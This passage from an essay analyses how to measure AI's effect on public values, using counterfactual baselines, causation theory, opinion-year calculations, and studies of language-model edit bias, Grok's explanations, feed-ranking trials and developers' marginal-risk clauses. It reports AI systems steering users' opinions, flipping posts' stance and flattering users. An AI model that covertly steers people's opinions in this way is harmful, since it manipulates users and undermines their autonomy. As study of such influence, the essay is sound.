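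With late release, laboratories build the same systems on the same dates but keep them from the public for ten years. Their staff and probably some governments use the systems in the meantime, so AI could still affect people's jobs, medicines and elections. Anyone using this baseline also has to decide whether the public of 2032 gets the chatbot of 2022 or whatever the laboratories have built by then.

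With slow adoption, companies release their AI products when they actually did, but people take ten years longer to start using them. Everyone has still heard of AI, investors still put a lot of money into it, and politicians still argue about it.

Suppose a teacher has stopped setting essays as homework because she suspects her pupils of using ChatGPT. If AI had been invented a decade later, she would still be setting essays in 2026 and trusting the results. If AI had arrived on time but people had been slow to adopt it, she might have read enough about cheating to distrust pupils who had never used ChatGPT. Her distrust therefore counts as an effect of AI when the baseline is late invention, but perhaps not when it is slow adoption.

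Late invention is the closest relative of a world in which nobody invented AI, and "a decade later" has that meaning from here on.

### The date of judgement

A world where AI is invented ten years late is the same as a world without AI until the delayed AI arrives. If "AI" means the chatbots that began with ChatGPT, it would arrive in November 2032, so anyone asking in 2026 what chatbots have done to public values will get the same answer from either baseline. If "AI" means deep learning and we date it from 2012, it would have arrived in 2022, and the public in that world might in 2026 be getting roughly the recommendations that we had in 2016.

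The two histories may converge once AI arrives in the delayed one. Suppose chatbots turn a country's voters against bullfighting, and parliament bans it eight years after the chatbots arrive. If they had arrived ten years later, parliament would have banned it in year 18. In year 12, bullfighting is banned in only one history, so someone judging then would conclude that AI caused the ban. Someone judging in year 25 would find a ban in both and conclude that AI's earlier arrival made no difference.

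If the country would never have banned bullfighting without chatbots, then in a comparison with a world without AI, the ban still counts as an effect of AI in year 25 and in year 100. So the two comparisons give the same result for the ban in year 12 but opposite results by year 25.

### Whether hastening a change is causing it

If AI only brought the ban forward, did AI cause it? Philosophers have used forest fires to argue about this kind of question. *Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987) describes a forest that gets heavy rain in April and electrical storms in May and June. The June lightning sets the forest on fire, but without the April rain it would have burned in May.

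If rain in April delays a fire from May to June, two respectable ideas together imply that the rain caused the June fire. The first is the philosopher Lawrence Lombard's view that an event's time is essential to it, so a fire in May would have been a different fire. The second is the counterfactual analysis of causation, on which, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the rain, there would have been a May fire instead of the June one. Hardly anyone would say that the rain caused the June fire, and Bennett thinks no theory should persuade us to accept that it did.

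Hastening an event seems different from delaying it. We say that lightning caused a forest fire without first asking whether the forest would have burned in some other year. Bennett proposes that to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". By this standard, chatbots cause a bullfighting ban if they bring it forward by ten years, but not if they delay it by ten years.

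Bennett also considers whether "the rain caused the fire" might be true but misleading. If a nurse's therapy postpones a patient's stroke by a month, we refuse to say that the therapy caused the stroke. Perhaps we refuse only because saying so would suggest that the nurse did something bad. But Bennett asks why it would suggest that, unless causing a stroke already means bringing it on sooner.

The philosopher Penelope Mackie replied in 1992 that the difference comes from how hastening and delaying relate to prevention. The rain delayed the fire by preventing one in May, and we are reluctant to say that something caused what it had just prevented. This matters more than whether the event moves forwards or backwards in time. Suppose a lecturer plans to visit Greece in October, but a timetable change makes that impossible, so she goes in September. The change hastened her holiday, but we wouldn't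 say it caused the holiday. Or suppose a man with a snakebite receives an antidote and dies of a reaction to it, ten hours later than the venom would have killed him. The antidote delayed his death and also caused it. Mackie's explanation is compatible with the view that delayers are generally not causes, though she leans towards thinking that they always are and that saying so merely sounds odd.

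I find the prevention account more convincing for cases like the holiday, but measuring AI-caused change doesn't require us to settle the dispute.

The relevant outcome is which values people hold on a given date, and Bennett himself separates claims about events, such as the fire, from claims about facts, such as that the forest was still standing in late May. The rain plainly explains why it was still standing. Similarly, if chatbots delay a ban on bullfighting until year 18, they explain why bullfighting is legal in year 12, whether or not they "caused the ban".

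### Counting people and counting years

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with illnesses that a harmful exposure may have brought forward. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers who received radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, six of them in the last five years. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it by the end of the 20 years.

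The difference of six is the number of excess cases, meaning people who would not have been ill by the end of the 20 years without the radiation. But the radiation may have harmed more than six. If it made leukaemia come five years early in everyone who was going to get it, it harmed all 24, and 18 of them are accelerated cases, people who would have fallen ill within the 20 years anyway, but later. Or it may have caused mutations in six men and done nothing to the others.

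Let $A_0$ be the number of cases that the radiation did not affect, $A_1$ the accelerated cases and $A_2$ the excess cases. The excess fraction and the fraction that radiation helped to cause are

$$\frac{A_2}{A_0+A_1+A_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{A_1+A_2}{A_0+A_1+A_2}.$$

The excess fraction is 25 per cent in both stories. The other fraction is 100 per cent if the radiation brought every case forward and 25 per cent if it caused six mutations. Even with a perfect comparison group, we could learn only that $A_0+A_1=18$, and a larger study would not separate the two numbers. Greenland and Robins point out that separating them takes strong assumptions about how the exposure leads to disease. This matters in court, because a rule that compensates anyone whose illness was probably due to radiation would pay all 24 men in one story and none in the other.

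In a hypothetical village, 24 people turn against bullfighting within 20 years of getting chatbots, and 18 would have done so in that time without them. Chatbots may have persuaded six people who would never otherwise have changed their minds, or all 24 may have changed their minds sooner than they would have anyway. Surveys comparing this village with a similar one without chatbots could not show which happened. Interviews might help a little, but people are poor judges of what they would have come to think without chatbots.

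If an outcome is bound to happen, the number of excess cases eventually falls to zero. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed all of them, but 120 years after infection there are no excess deaths, because they would all have died by then without rabies. Likewise, if everyone in the village would have turned against bullfighting within 50 years without AI, a comparison in year 50 will show no AI-caused change, even if chatbots made every villager change their mind sooner.

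When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest estimating the years of life that people lost. For values one could count opinion-years, the gap between the two histories summed over time. If $A(t)$ people hold a view at time $t$, and $B(t)$ would have held it in the comparison world, the total up to the date of judgement $T$ is

$$Y(T)=\int_0^T \big(A(t)-B(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Suppose a country has ten million adults, and opposition to bullfighting rises from 30 to 70 per cent ten years earlier than it otherwise would have. The total is 4 million people times ten years, or 40 million opinion-years. It stays at 40 million however late we judge, although the gap on any late date is zero. The measure also avoids the problem of the 24 villagers, because we need to know only how many people hold the view each year, not which of them AI influenced.

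Opinion-years also have weaknesses. A decade in which AI made a view more popular can cancel a decade in which AI made it less popular, so one should report the gains and losses separately. The total also doesn't reflect how people changed their minds. Greenland and Robins make the related point that homelessness would matter as a cause of death even if some of the people saved by shelter soon died of chronic alcoholism. If a chatbot tricks a woman out of her faith a month before she would have lost it anyway, her loss by this measure is only one month, but she may reasonably mind much more than that.

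### When AI keeps a value from changing

AI can also slow a change down. We can calculate by how much using the model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which each user's assistant pulls her towards its record of her past values.

Imagine a town where people like green lawns and think nothing of watering them. A long drought begins, and saving water becomes the value that suits the town's situation. Let 0 stand for the old attitude and 1 for the new one, so that the fitting value $E$ jumps from 0 to 1. For simplicity, neighbours do not influence each other and values do not wander at random. Each year, experience closes 0.2 of the distance between a resident's value $V$ and the fitting value. Her assistant's record $M$ moves a tenth of the way towards her current value each year, and the assistant pulls her towards that record with a strength of 0.3:

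$$V(t+1)=V(t)+0.3\,\big(M(t)-V(t)\big)+0.2\,\big(1-V(t)\big).$$

Both start at 0. In the first year she moves to 0.20. In the second, experience adds 0.16, but her assistant still treats her as someone who loves lawns and pulls her back by 0.06, to 0.30. Without the assistant she would have reached 0.36. After five years she is at 0.42 with the assistant and would have been at 0.67 without it.

In the late-arrival scenario, the assistants come ten years after the drought begins and start with an accurate record of each resident. The average resident's value is then as follows.

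| Years since the drought began | Assistants from the start | Assistants ten years later | No assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Opinion ends in the same place in all three histories, so assistants only delay this town's change in opinion. Summed over all years, the gap between having assistants from the start and never having them is $\alpha/(\lambda w)$, where $\alpha$ is the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it updates its record and $w$ is the strength of experience. Here that is $0.3/(0.1\times 0.2)=15$ opinion-years per resident, where one opinion-year means one resident being a full unit behind for one year. If the baseline is instead assistants that arrive ten years later, the gap is 13.4. Most of the loss therefore comes from having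 assistants during the first ten years of the drought, when residents had the most to learn.

If the drought ends after five years, most of the change may never happen. The average resident would have passed the halfway point in the fourth year without assistants, but with them she gets only to 0.42 before the rain returns and saving water stops being useful. A pollster who asked residents which side of the halfway point they were on would find that they had never changed their minds, although without AI they would have. Greenland and Robins treat prevention as the mirror image of causation, because the absence of a factor that prevents something would bring that thing about.

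The assistant's pull in this example is three times the paper's default, and nobody has measured it in a real town. In the experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite as evidence of AI's influence, AI moved people to new positions, whereas the model assumes that it pulls them back to their old ones. In one experiment, people who wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one view moved towards that view. In another, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

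### When a delay changes the destination

Tomašev and colleagues describe the slow recovery in their simulations as a model of value lock-in, meaning that values become stuck for a very long time. In their equations for a single user, however, the user eventually reaches the fitting value, provided that value doesn't move again. With all other settings at the paper's defaults, a user whose assistant pulls with a strength of 0.5 still has 37 per cent of the distance left 120 steps after a sudden jump in the fitting value, compared with 6 per cent for a pull of 0.1.

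A delay can change where people's values end up only if those values affect the conditions that later shape them. Suppose the town council votes in year five on how to deal with the drought. If residents' average opinion is past the halfway point, the council restricts watering for good. Otherwise it builds a pipeline from a distant river, and saving water becomes pointless. With assistants from the start, the average in year five is 0.42, so the council builds the pipeline and residents return to their lawns. If the assistants come ten years later, the average in year five is 0.67, and the council restricts watering. The late assistants then slow the remaining change but don't reverse it. A century later, the town has lawns in the first case and gravel in the second, and the total of opinion-years is still growing.

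If a country settles its rules on privacy, schooling or political advertising before AI arrives, AI companies have to adapt to them. If AI comes first, the companies and their customers have a say in the rules, and people may come to regard what the rules permit as normal. This is one of the better reasons to think that a ten-year delay could have permanent effects, although old rules don't always survive a new technology.

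A delay also means that more people grow up without AI. Tomašev and colleagues cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart for the view that people who grow up amid scarcity tend to value conformity for life, while those who grow up in stability tend to value self-expression. If early experience of AI also shapes people's values for life, a ten-year delay would add ten years' worth of children whose values formed without it. The last of them might live for another 80 years, so the histories with and without the delay could take most of a century to converge. After those people die, the difference would last only if they had passed their values on to their children or written them into law.

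### Evidence from real differences in timing

Researchers can't run an experiment that delays AI for half the world, but AI has reached some places later than others. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing the block.

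The study measured computer code rather than values, and the ban was too short to reveal much about values anyway. If chatbots shift some opinion by as much as one percentage point a year, four weeks without them would make a difference of about 0.08 points. To distinguish that from chance, a pollster would have to interview more than three million people in Italy and as many in a comparison country. Researchers could use the ban to study how people react when they lose a tool they already use, but they could learn little from it about growing up without one.

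Staggered releases allow longer comparisons between countries. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the European Union until July. But Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so comparing them with Americans would show only the effect of having one more chatbot. Companies also tend to delay releases where privacy law is strict, and people in those places may have had different values to begin with.

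Studies of older technologies come closer to what we need. The comparison of Indian villages with and without cable television measured values. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) used the gradual spread of fast mobile internet across 116 countries and found that it lowered people's approval of their governments, but approval is closer to an opinion about politicians than to a value. Such studies could also test whether a technology only speeds up a change that would have happened anyway. If so, places that got the technology late should catch up with places that got it early. If a gap remains long after everyone has it, its early arrival probably changed the values people ended up with. Researchers would have to ask the same questions for decades to find out.

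### A decade and "an extra year or two"

Most of the delays that people in AI now discuss are much shorter than a decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for slower improvement of AI models. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He does not call for halting training.

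Amodei's delay also begins from a different point. By September 2026 people had been using chatbots for almost four years, so a slowdown would not change whatever effects chatbots had already had on public values. His proposal concerns the effects of AI that nobody has built yet. If developers follow it, the slower history will be the actual one, and anyone who wants to know what the slowdown did will have to imagine the faster one.

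The two delays would also differ in what researchers could study during them. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If AI had been invented ten years later, researchers would have had even less to study in the meantime. They could have thought about AI in general, as some did before 2012, but not examined the systems that caused the trouble. Amodei's delay of a year or two would come when capable models already exist, and he adds that it would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use them.

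Proposed and actual delays to AI development range from about two weeks to many years. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, an open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and OpenAI paused training on its latest model in 2026 for a little more than two weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI's self-improvement. Lifland's (2026) reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, comes much closer to a decade, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and favouring a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

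These proposals are mainly about safety, and none estimates an effect on public values. If a delay only postpones a change in values, its effect in opinion-years is proportional to its length, so a two-year delay would have a fifth of the effect of a ten-year one. But a delay could also change which values people end up with, and shortening it wouldn't reduce every such effect in proportion. Two years is still long enough for a parliament to pass a law, but it covers much less of a childhood. A child who is eight when the delay begins would be ten after two years, with most of her adolescence left to spend with the new systems, and an adult after ten.

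## If different AI systems had been deployed

Even someone who thinks AI was bound to arrive when it did can ask what would have happened if developers had released different systems. In this comparison world, people have used AI for as long and as much as they have in ours. A ministry choosing between two chatbots for its schools makes this kind of comparison, as does an engineer deciding how to train the next model.

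Anyone who uses the baseline "if different AI systems had been deployed" still has to say which systems they mean. Chatbots could have been blunter, more religious or less eager to agree, and the public might have come to hold different values in each case.

### This system rather than that one

*Contrastive Explanation* (2012) points out that "Adam ate the apple because he was hungry" can sound true or false depending on the alternative. Hunger may explain why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he chose it over the pear, which would have filled him just as well.

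Some philosophers think causes work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes a case from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking causes cancer compared with not smoking, but prevents it compared with heavy smoking. Hitchcock denies that there is a further fact about what moderate smoking does on its own. Jonathan Schaffer adds an alternative for the effect too, so that a full causal claim has four parts: the cause, its alternative, the effect, and its alternative. If Pablo picks blue paint rather than red, his choice explains why the canvas is blue rather than red, but not why it is blue rather than green.

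Lumping the alternatives together doesn't help. In *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (1993), Hitchcock discusses a drug trial in which patients recover with a probability of 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. We might test the moderate dose by comparing it with "no moderate dose". If half of the other patients get the placebo and half get the strong dose, their probability of recovery is 0.55, so the moderate dose seems to do harm. It seems to do good only if there are more than five placebo patients for every two on the strong dose. The result therefore depends on how many of the other patients get each treatment, but what a drug does to one patient's body can't depend on what doctors give to the others.

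"Different AI" is also a mixture. Some other chatbots would have made the public warmer towards immigrants than ours have, and some would have made it colder, so an average over all of them depends on how many of each we happen to imagine. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that a causal claim is well defined only when either all of the alternatives bear the right relation to the other outcomes or none of them do. Comparing a chatbot with every alternative will rarely meet this condition, but comparing it with one specific alternative can.

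Other philosophers reply that causation has only two parts, a cause and an effect. If Jane would not have developed cancer without smoking, then her smoking caused it, and people say "the short circuit caused the fire" without mentioning an alternative. This is a fair point about how people talk, but it works best where the absence of the cause has an obvious meaning, as it does with smoking. The absence of a particular chatbot is less clear, because a school that turns one down will probably buy another.

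Courts often have to name the alternative too. Schaffer (2010), in *Contrastive causation in the law*, argues that a court must compare what happened with a specific outcome in which the plaintiff was better off, rather than just imagine the defendant's conduct away. If a speeding driver hits a cyclist, for example, we want to know whether the cyclist would have been hurt if the driver had kept to the limit, not what would have happened if cars had never been invented.

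### Choosing the alternative

A rival company's model is the easiest alternative to study because it already exists. Researchers can give both models the same task on the same day and compare the results. But rivals may resemble each other so closely that researchers find almost no difference.

The alternative could also be a system trained towards another goal. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist adds up his scores as they come in. Carroll and colleagues also consider one that learns his preferences at the start and serves those from then on. If Bob starts as his natural self, the second system leaves him alone, so compared with it, the first system caused his conversion. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, both systems keep showing him conspiracy content. The comparison then finds no effect, although he would have drifted back if neither system had done anything.

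That result follows from how this baseline attributes change. Suppose the actual system shifts some value by $c+a$ and the alternative would have shifted it by $c+b$, where $c$ is whatever AI of either kind would have done. The AI-caused change is

$$(c+a)-(c+b)=a-b.$$

The common part $c$ cancels out because it is also in the baseline. If a woman has stopped calling her sister for advice because any chatbot answers at three in the morning, comparing chatbots won't show that change. The ministry can reasonably ignore $c$ if it has already decided to buy a chatbot, but not if it is still deciding whether schools should have one.

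A third possibility is that churches, unions and regions, for example, each run their own AI systems. This may change how values are spread across the public without changing the average, so a baseline of one average would not show the change.

Finally, a social network could have shown people an unranked feed, with posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. This is a borderline case because it takes AI out of one product and leaves it everywhere else, rather than deploying a different AI system. *The non-occurrence of events* (McDonnell, 2019) distinguishes two ways an event can fail to occur, by being removed or by being changed. An unranked feed removes the AI from the feed, while a differently ranked one changes it.

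### What rival models have in common

Rival models seem to resemble each other in at least one respect. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied what happens when people use a language model to polish their online writing, as LinkedIn let users do for more than two years. They gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) human-written posts to improve, or single arguments to turn into posts, on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

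Tsirtsis and colleagues built classifiers that score a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. In the main analysis they kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, because people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted them. Even so, Gemma 3 12B's edits shifted posts about feminism, abortion and climate change towards "in favour", and posts about atheism towards "against". Models from the other families mostly shifted posts in the same directions. The researchers suggest this may be because developers trained the models on much the same internet text.

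The excluded edits show how much the models differ in strength. The table gives the percentage of posts that ended up on the opposite side after a model "improved" them.

| Model | Against feminism, then for | Against acknowledging climate change, then for | For atheism, then against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61 | 57 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59 | 50 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 47 | 17 |
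| Qwen3 8B | 30 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 15 | 2 |

One person had mocked the United Nations for its alarm about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version said that Arctic ice was thinning and ended with a call for climate action. Flips in the other direction were much rarer, at under 2 per cent on feminism for all five of these models. GPT-5.6 Luna is an exception on atheism, where it flipped slightly more posts to support atheism than to oppose it.

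If a platform uses Gemma and the alternative is Ministral, the choice of model makes almost no difference to posts on feminism. If the alternative is GPT-5.6 Luna, the choice accounts for 42 of Gemma's 61 percentage points, and the other 19 belong to the baseline. A comparison with posts unaltered by any model would attribute all 61 to Gemma. Some of these flips may be classifier errors, since the classifiers got about 82 per cent of the human-written posts on feminism right. Such errors would affect the exact figures more than the large gap between models.

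The resemblance is in the systems' default behavior, which instructions can change. When Tsirtsis and colleagues began Gemma's instructions with one of six sentences, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", the bias shifted in the same direction as the sentence. On abortion, it weakened and even reversed as the sentence became more conservative. So anyone deploying the model could have given it different values by adding one sentence to its instructions.

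They also asked each model directly for its opinions, which correlated only moderately with its editing bias ($r=0.41$). The models expressed favourable views of atheism but still tended to edit posts against it. Anyone who chooses an alternative system by its stated opinions may therefore choose one that edits posts in much the same way as the deployed one.

### One line in Grok's instructions

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that makes its chatbot, Grok, give background on another user's post. X has published the instructions Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature and then change it. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three claims in each explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the 1,170 claims by the side they supported.

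For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims backed the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims backed the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a likely range of 9 to 38.

Then they left out each of the four guidelines in turn. One of them tells Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is slang for boldly frank). This line added about 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though it may not have been zero.

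This is about as well controlled as a comparison between systems can be, because the alternative differs from Grok only in missing one line. But the outcome is what Grok wrote, and nobody measured whether it changed readers' minds. The posts were also from 2016 and all about abortion.

### From edited posts to public opinion

To see what a small bias might do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. Each person holds an opinion $x_i$ between 0 and 1. At every step it becomes a mixture of the opinion she started with and what she reads from others:

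$$x_i(t+1)=s_i\,x_i(0)+(1-s_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is her stubbornness, the weight she gives to her starting opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is the influence that person $j$ has on her. The function $f$ is what the AI system does to an opinion on its way from writer to reader. In the simplest version,

$$f(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu,$$

so the system keeps a share $m$ of the writer's opinion and pulls the rest towards a point $\nu$. Without AI, $f(x)=x$.

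Imagine a population where everybody starts at 0.5 with a stubbornness of 0.3, and where the AI system keeps 0.8 of each opinion and pulls the rest towards 0.7. In the first round people write posts at 0.5, and the system turns them into posts at 0.54. Readers move to $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.54=0.528$. They now write from 0.528, the system raises that to about 0.562, and readers move to 0.544. Opinion eventually settles where another round changes nothing:

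$$x=\frac{s\,x(0)+(1-s)(1-m)\,\nu}{1-(1-s)\,m}=\frac{0.15+0.098}{0.44}\approx0.564.$$

A single edit adds 0.04, but the final shift is 0.064 because people respond to edited posts and the system then edits their responses.

How much of this did the AI system cause? The actual opinion is 0.564 in every row below.

| Comparison world | Opinion there | AI-caused change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.500 | 0.064 |
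| A rival that pulls towards 0.65 | 0.548 | 0.016 |
| A rival that pulls towards 0.4 | 0.468 | 0.095 |
| Half the public uses the actual system, half the rival at 0.4 | 0.516 | 0.048 |

The effect is four times as large when measured against no AI as when measured against the first rival. It is larger still when measured against the second rival, because that system shifts public values in the opposite direction.

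The last row assumes that users of the two systems read each other equally. If each half read only its own side's posts, one half would settle at 0.564 and the other at 0.468. The average would still be 0.516, but the public would be divided in a way it isn't in the actual world.

If two systems differ only in $\nu$, the difference between the opinions they produce doesn't depend on the starting opinion. Suppose everybody had started at 0.7. A system that pulls towards 0.7 would then leave opinion where it was, and a comparison with no AI would find no effect. A rival pulling towards 0.65 would have brought opinion down to 0.684, so a comparison with that rival finds the same 0.016 as before. A company could therefore truthfully say that its product had changed nobody's mind, even though its choice of product had affected what the public thinks.

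Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using the biases they had measured in Gemma. When 60 per cent of users let the model edit their posts on abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits. The shift was greatest when users were not very stubborn and the two sides were almost equal in number. These simulations assume that readers take an edited post at face value, but people who know that software makes every post more enthusiastic may learn to discount the enthusiasm. Nobody has yet measured the effect on a real platform.

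### Experiments that changed the feed

Social media feeds are the one case in which researchers have swapped systems for thousands of real users and then asked about their politics. In the largest early attempt, academics worked with Meta around the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

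In a companion study, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's ranking but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. This didn't measurably change attitudes either. Many readers concluded that feed algorithms had little influence on politics.

Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that the ranked feed had changed during the study because Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. If so, the experiment compared an unranked feed with an algorithm that restricted misinformation more than usual, and we learn less from it about the one Facebook normally used. Researchers may therefore need to describe the actual system as well as the alternative, since companies change their systems all the time.

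*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial with a different result. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a ranked or an unranked feed for about seven weeks. The trial was in effect two experiments, because some participants had previously used the unranked feed and others the ranked one.

Switching from the unranked feed to the ranked one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the unranked one had little effect. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues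 may shift more quickly than deeper political identities. A seven-week trial could easily miss those slower changes.

The trial also suggests why turning the algorithm off had so little effect. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and people who saw the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people kept following the activists after the ranking stopped. An unranked feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the activists' posts still appeared in their feeds.

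Switching the algorithm off now is therefore different from never having had it on, and the Meta studies tested only the first. Their results are compatible with Facebook's algorithm having had a substantial effect in earlier years, but they don't show that it did. Neither does the trial on X, a different network with a different algorithm. Even on X, the contrast between switching on and switching off needs some caution. The trial randomly selected who switched within each group, but people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who prefer an unranked feed may be easier or harder to influence.

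These trials also share a limit with the study of cable television in Indian villages, because nearly everyone else still had the ranked feed and politicians kept writing posts to suit it.

An unranked feed is also a poor guide to what a better ranking could do. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly during the 2024 election campaign, using a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them cooler by a similar amount. The effect was small, but it came from reranking only one kind of post, without X's cooperation.

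### When a rival would have done the same

Suppose that a company called Aster releases a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything its users say, and after some years 30 per cent of the public think that apologising is a sign of weakness. Without such chatbots, the figure would have been 20 per cent. But another company, Birch, had an almost identical product ready. If Aster had not released its chatbot, the same people would have used Birch's, and the figure would still be 30 per cent.

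Compared with a world where only Birch releases its chatbot, Aster had no effect. If Birch also released its chatbot, and the public would have used either one in the same way, Birch had no effect either. Yet together the companies added ten points, even though their separate effects add up to zero. This is another case of overdetermination, like Bob's three apps.

It matters whether Birch's chatbot was in use or only in reserve. If Birch never released it, then every user who learned to despise apologies learned it from Aster's. Most people would say that Aster caused the change and that Birch only would have. The case is harder when both causes are active, and courts have had to deal with it. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts have held a person who started one of them liable. Otherwise each person could escape liability by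 pointing to the other. Some lawyers ask whether some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without the cause in question. Aster's chatbot meets this test, because it and its users would have been enough without Birch's.

This seems the right way to decide whether Aster bears responsibility, but it doesn't measure how much. Aster can have contributed to the public's contempt for apologies even if the public would be just as contemptuous without Aster. A journalist who asks whether Aster did this should therefore get a different answer from a minister who asks whether banning Aster would have helped.

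"Somebody else would have done it" is also a factual claim, and it may be false. Birch's chatbot might have been less flattering or arrived two years later. Or Birch might have started work only because Aster was succeeding. Google, for example, hurried out Bard after ChatGPT became popular. If a rival built its product in response to the first company's, neither product would exist without the first company, so that company made a large difference.

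### Marginal risk

AI developers use this kind of comparison in their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with dangerous capabilities. Its section on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to relax its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) contained a similar clause in a footnote, on the grounds that Anthropic would add only a little to a risk that already existed. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) likewise counted only catastrophes that a model would "uniquely enable", which excluded those that people could bring about just as easily with other tools.

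These documents deal with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks rather than with public values, and OpenAI's 2025 version dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. But the same baseline would work for values. A developer could argue that its chatbot flatters people no more than the chatbots they already use.

The problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers accept a system if it is at most 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, and each new system is exactly 5 per cent riskier. After 15 releases the risk has more than doubled, since $1.05^{15}\approx2.08$, although every release met the standard. Similarly, even if each chatbot were only slightly more flattering than the last, the public could end up with one that no developer would have been willing to release at the start.

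OpenAI's framework addresses part of this objection. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did, judges that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change publicly. It must also keep them stricter than the other developer's, which the framework presents as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. In its footnote, Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the American government for regulation. The broader defence of such clauses is that if a dangerous system is already available to everyone, strict rules at another company protect hardly anybody and may drive customers to the careless developer.

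This is a good reply to the charge that developers will undercut each other, because a company that always stays stricter than its laxest rival can't set a new low. But it can still weaken its safeguards a lot. If most companies have safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and one has safeguards rated 2, the rest could all drop to 3 and keep their word, provided they judged the added risk to be small. They would probably judge it small if each compared its own release with a market that already contained the worst system.

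Developers could instead compare every release with the systems available on one fixed date, which would show how small changes add up. But a company releasing the fifteenth system would have to answer for the whole increase since that date, even though the previous fourteen systems had caused most of it.

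## If only persuasive uses of AI were absent

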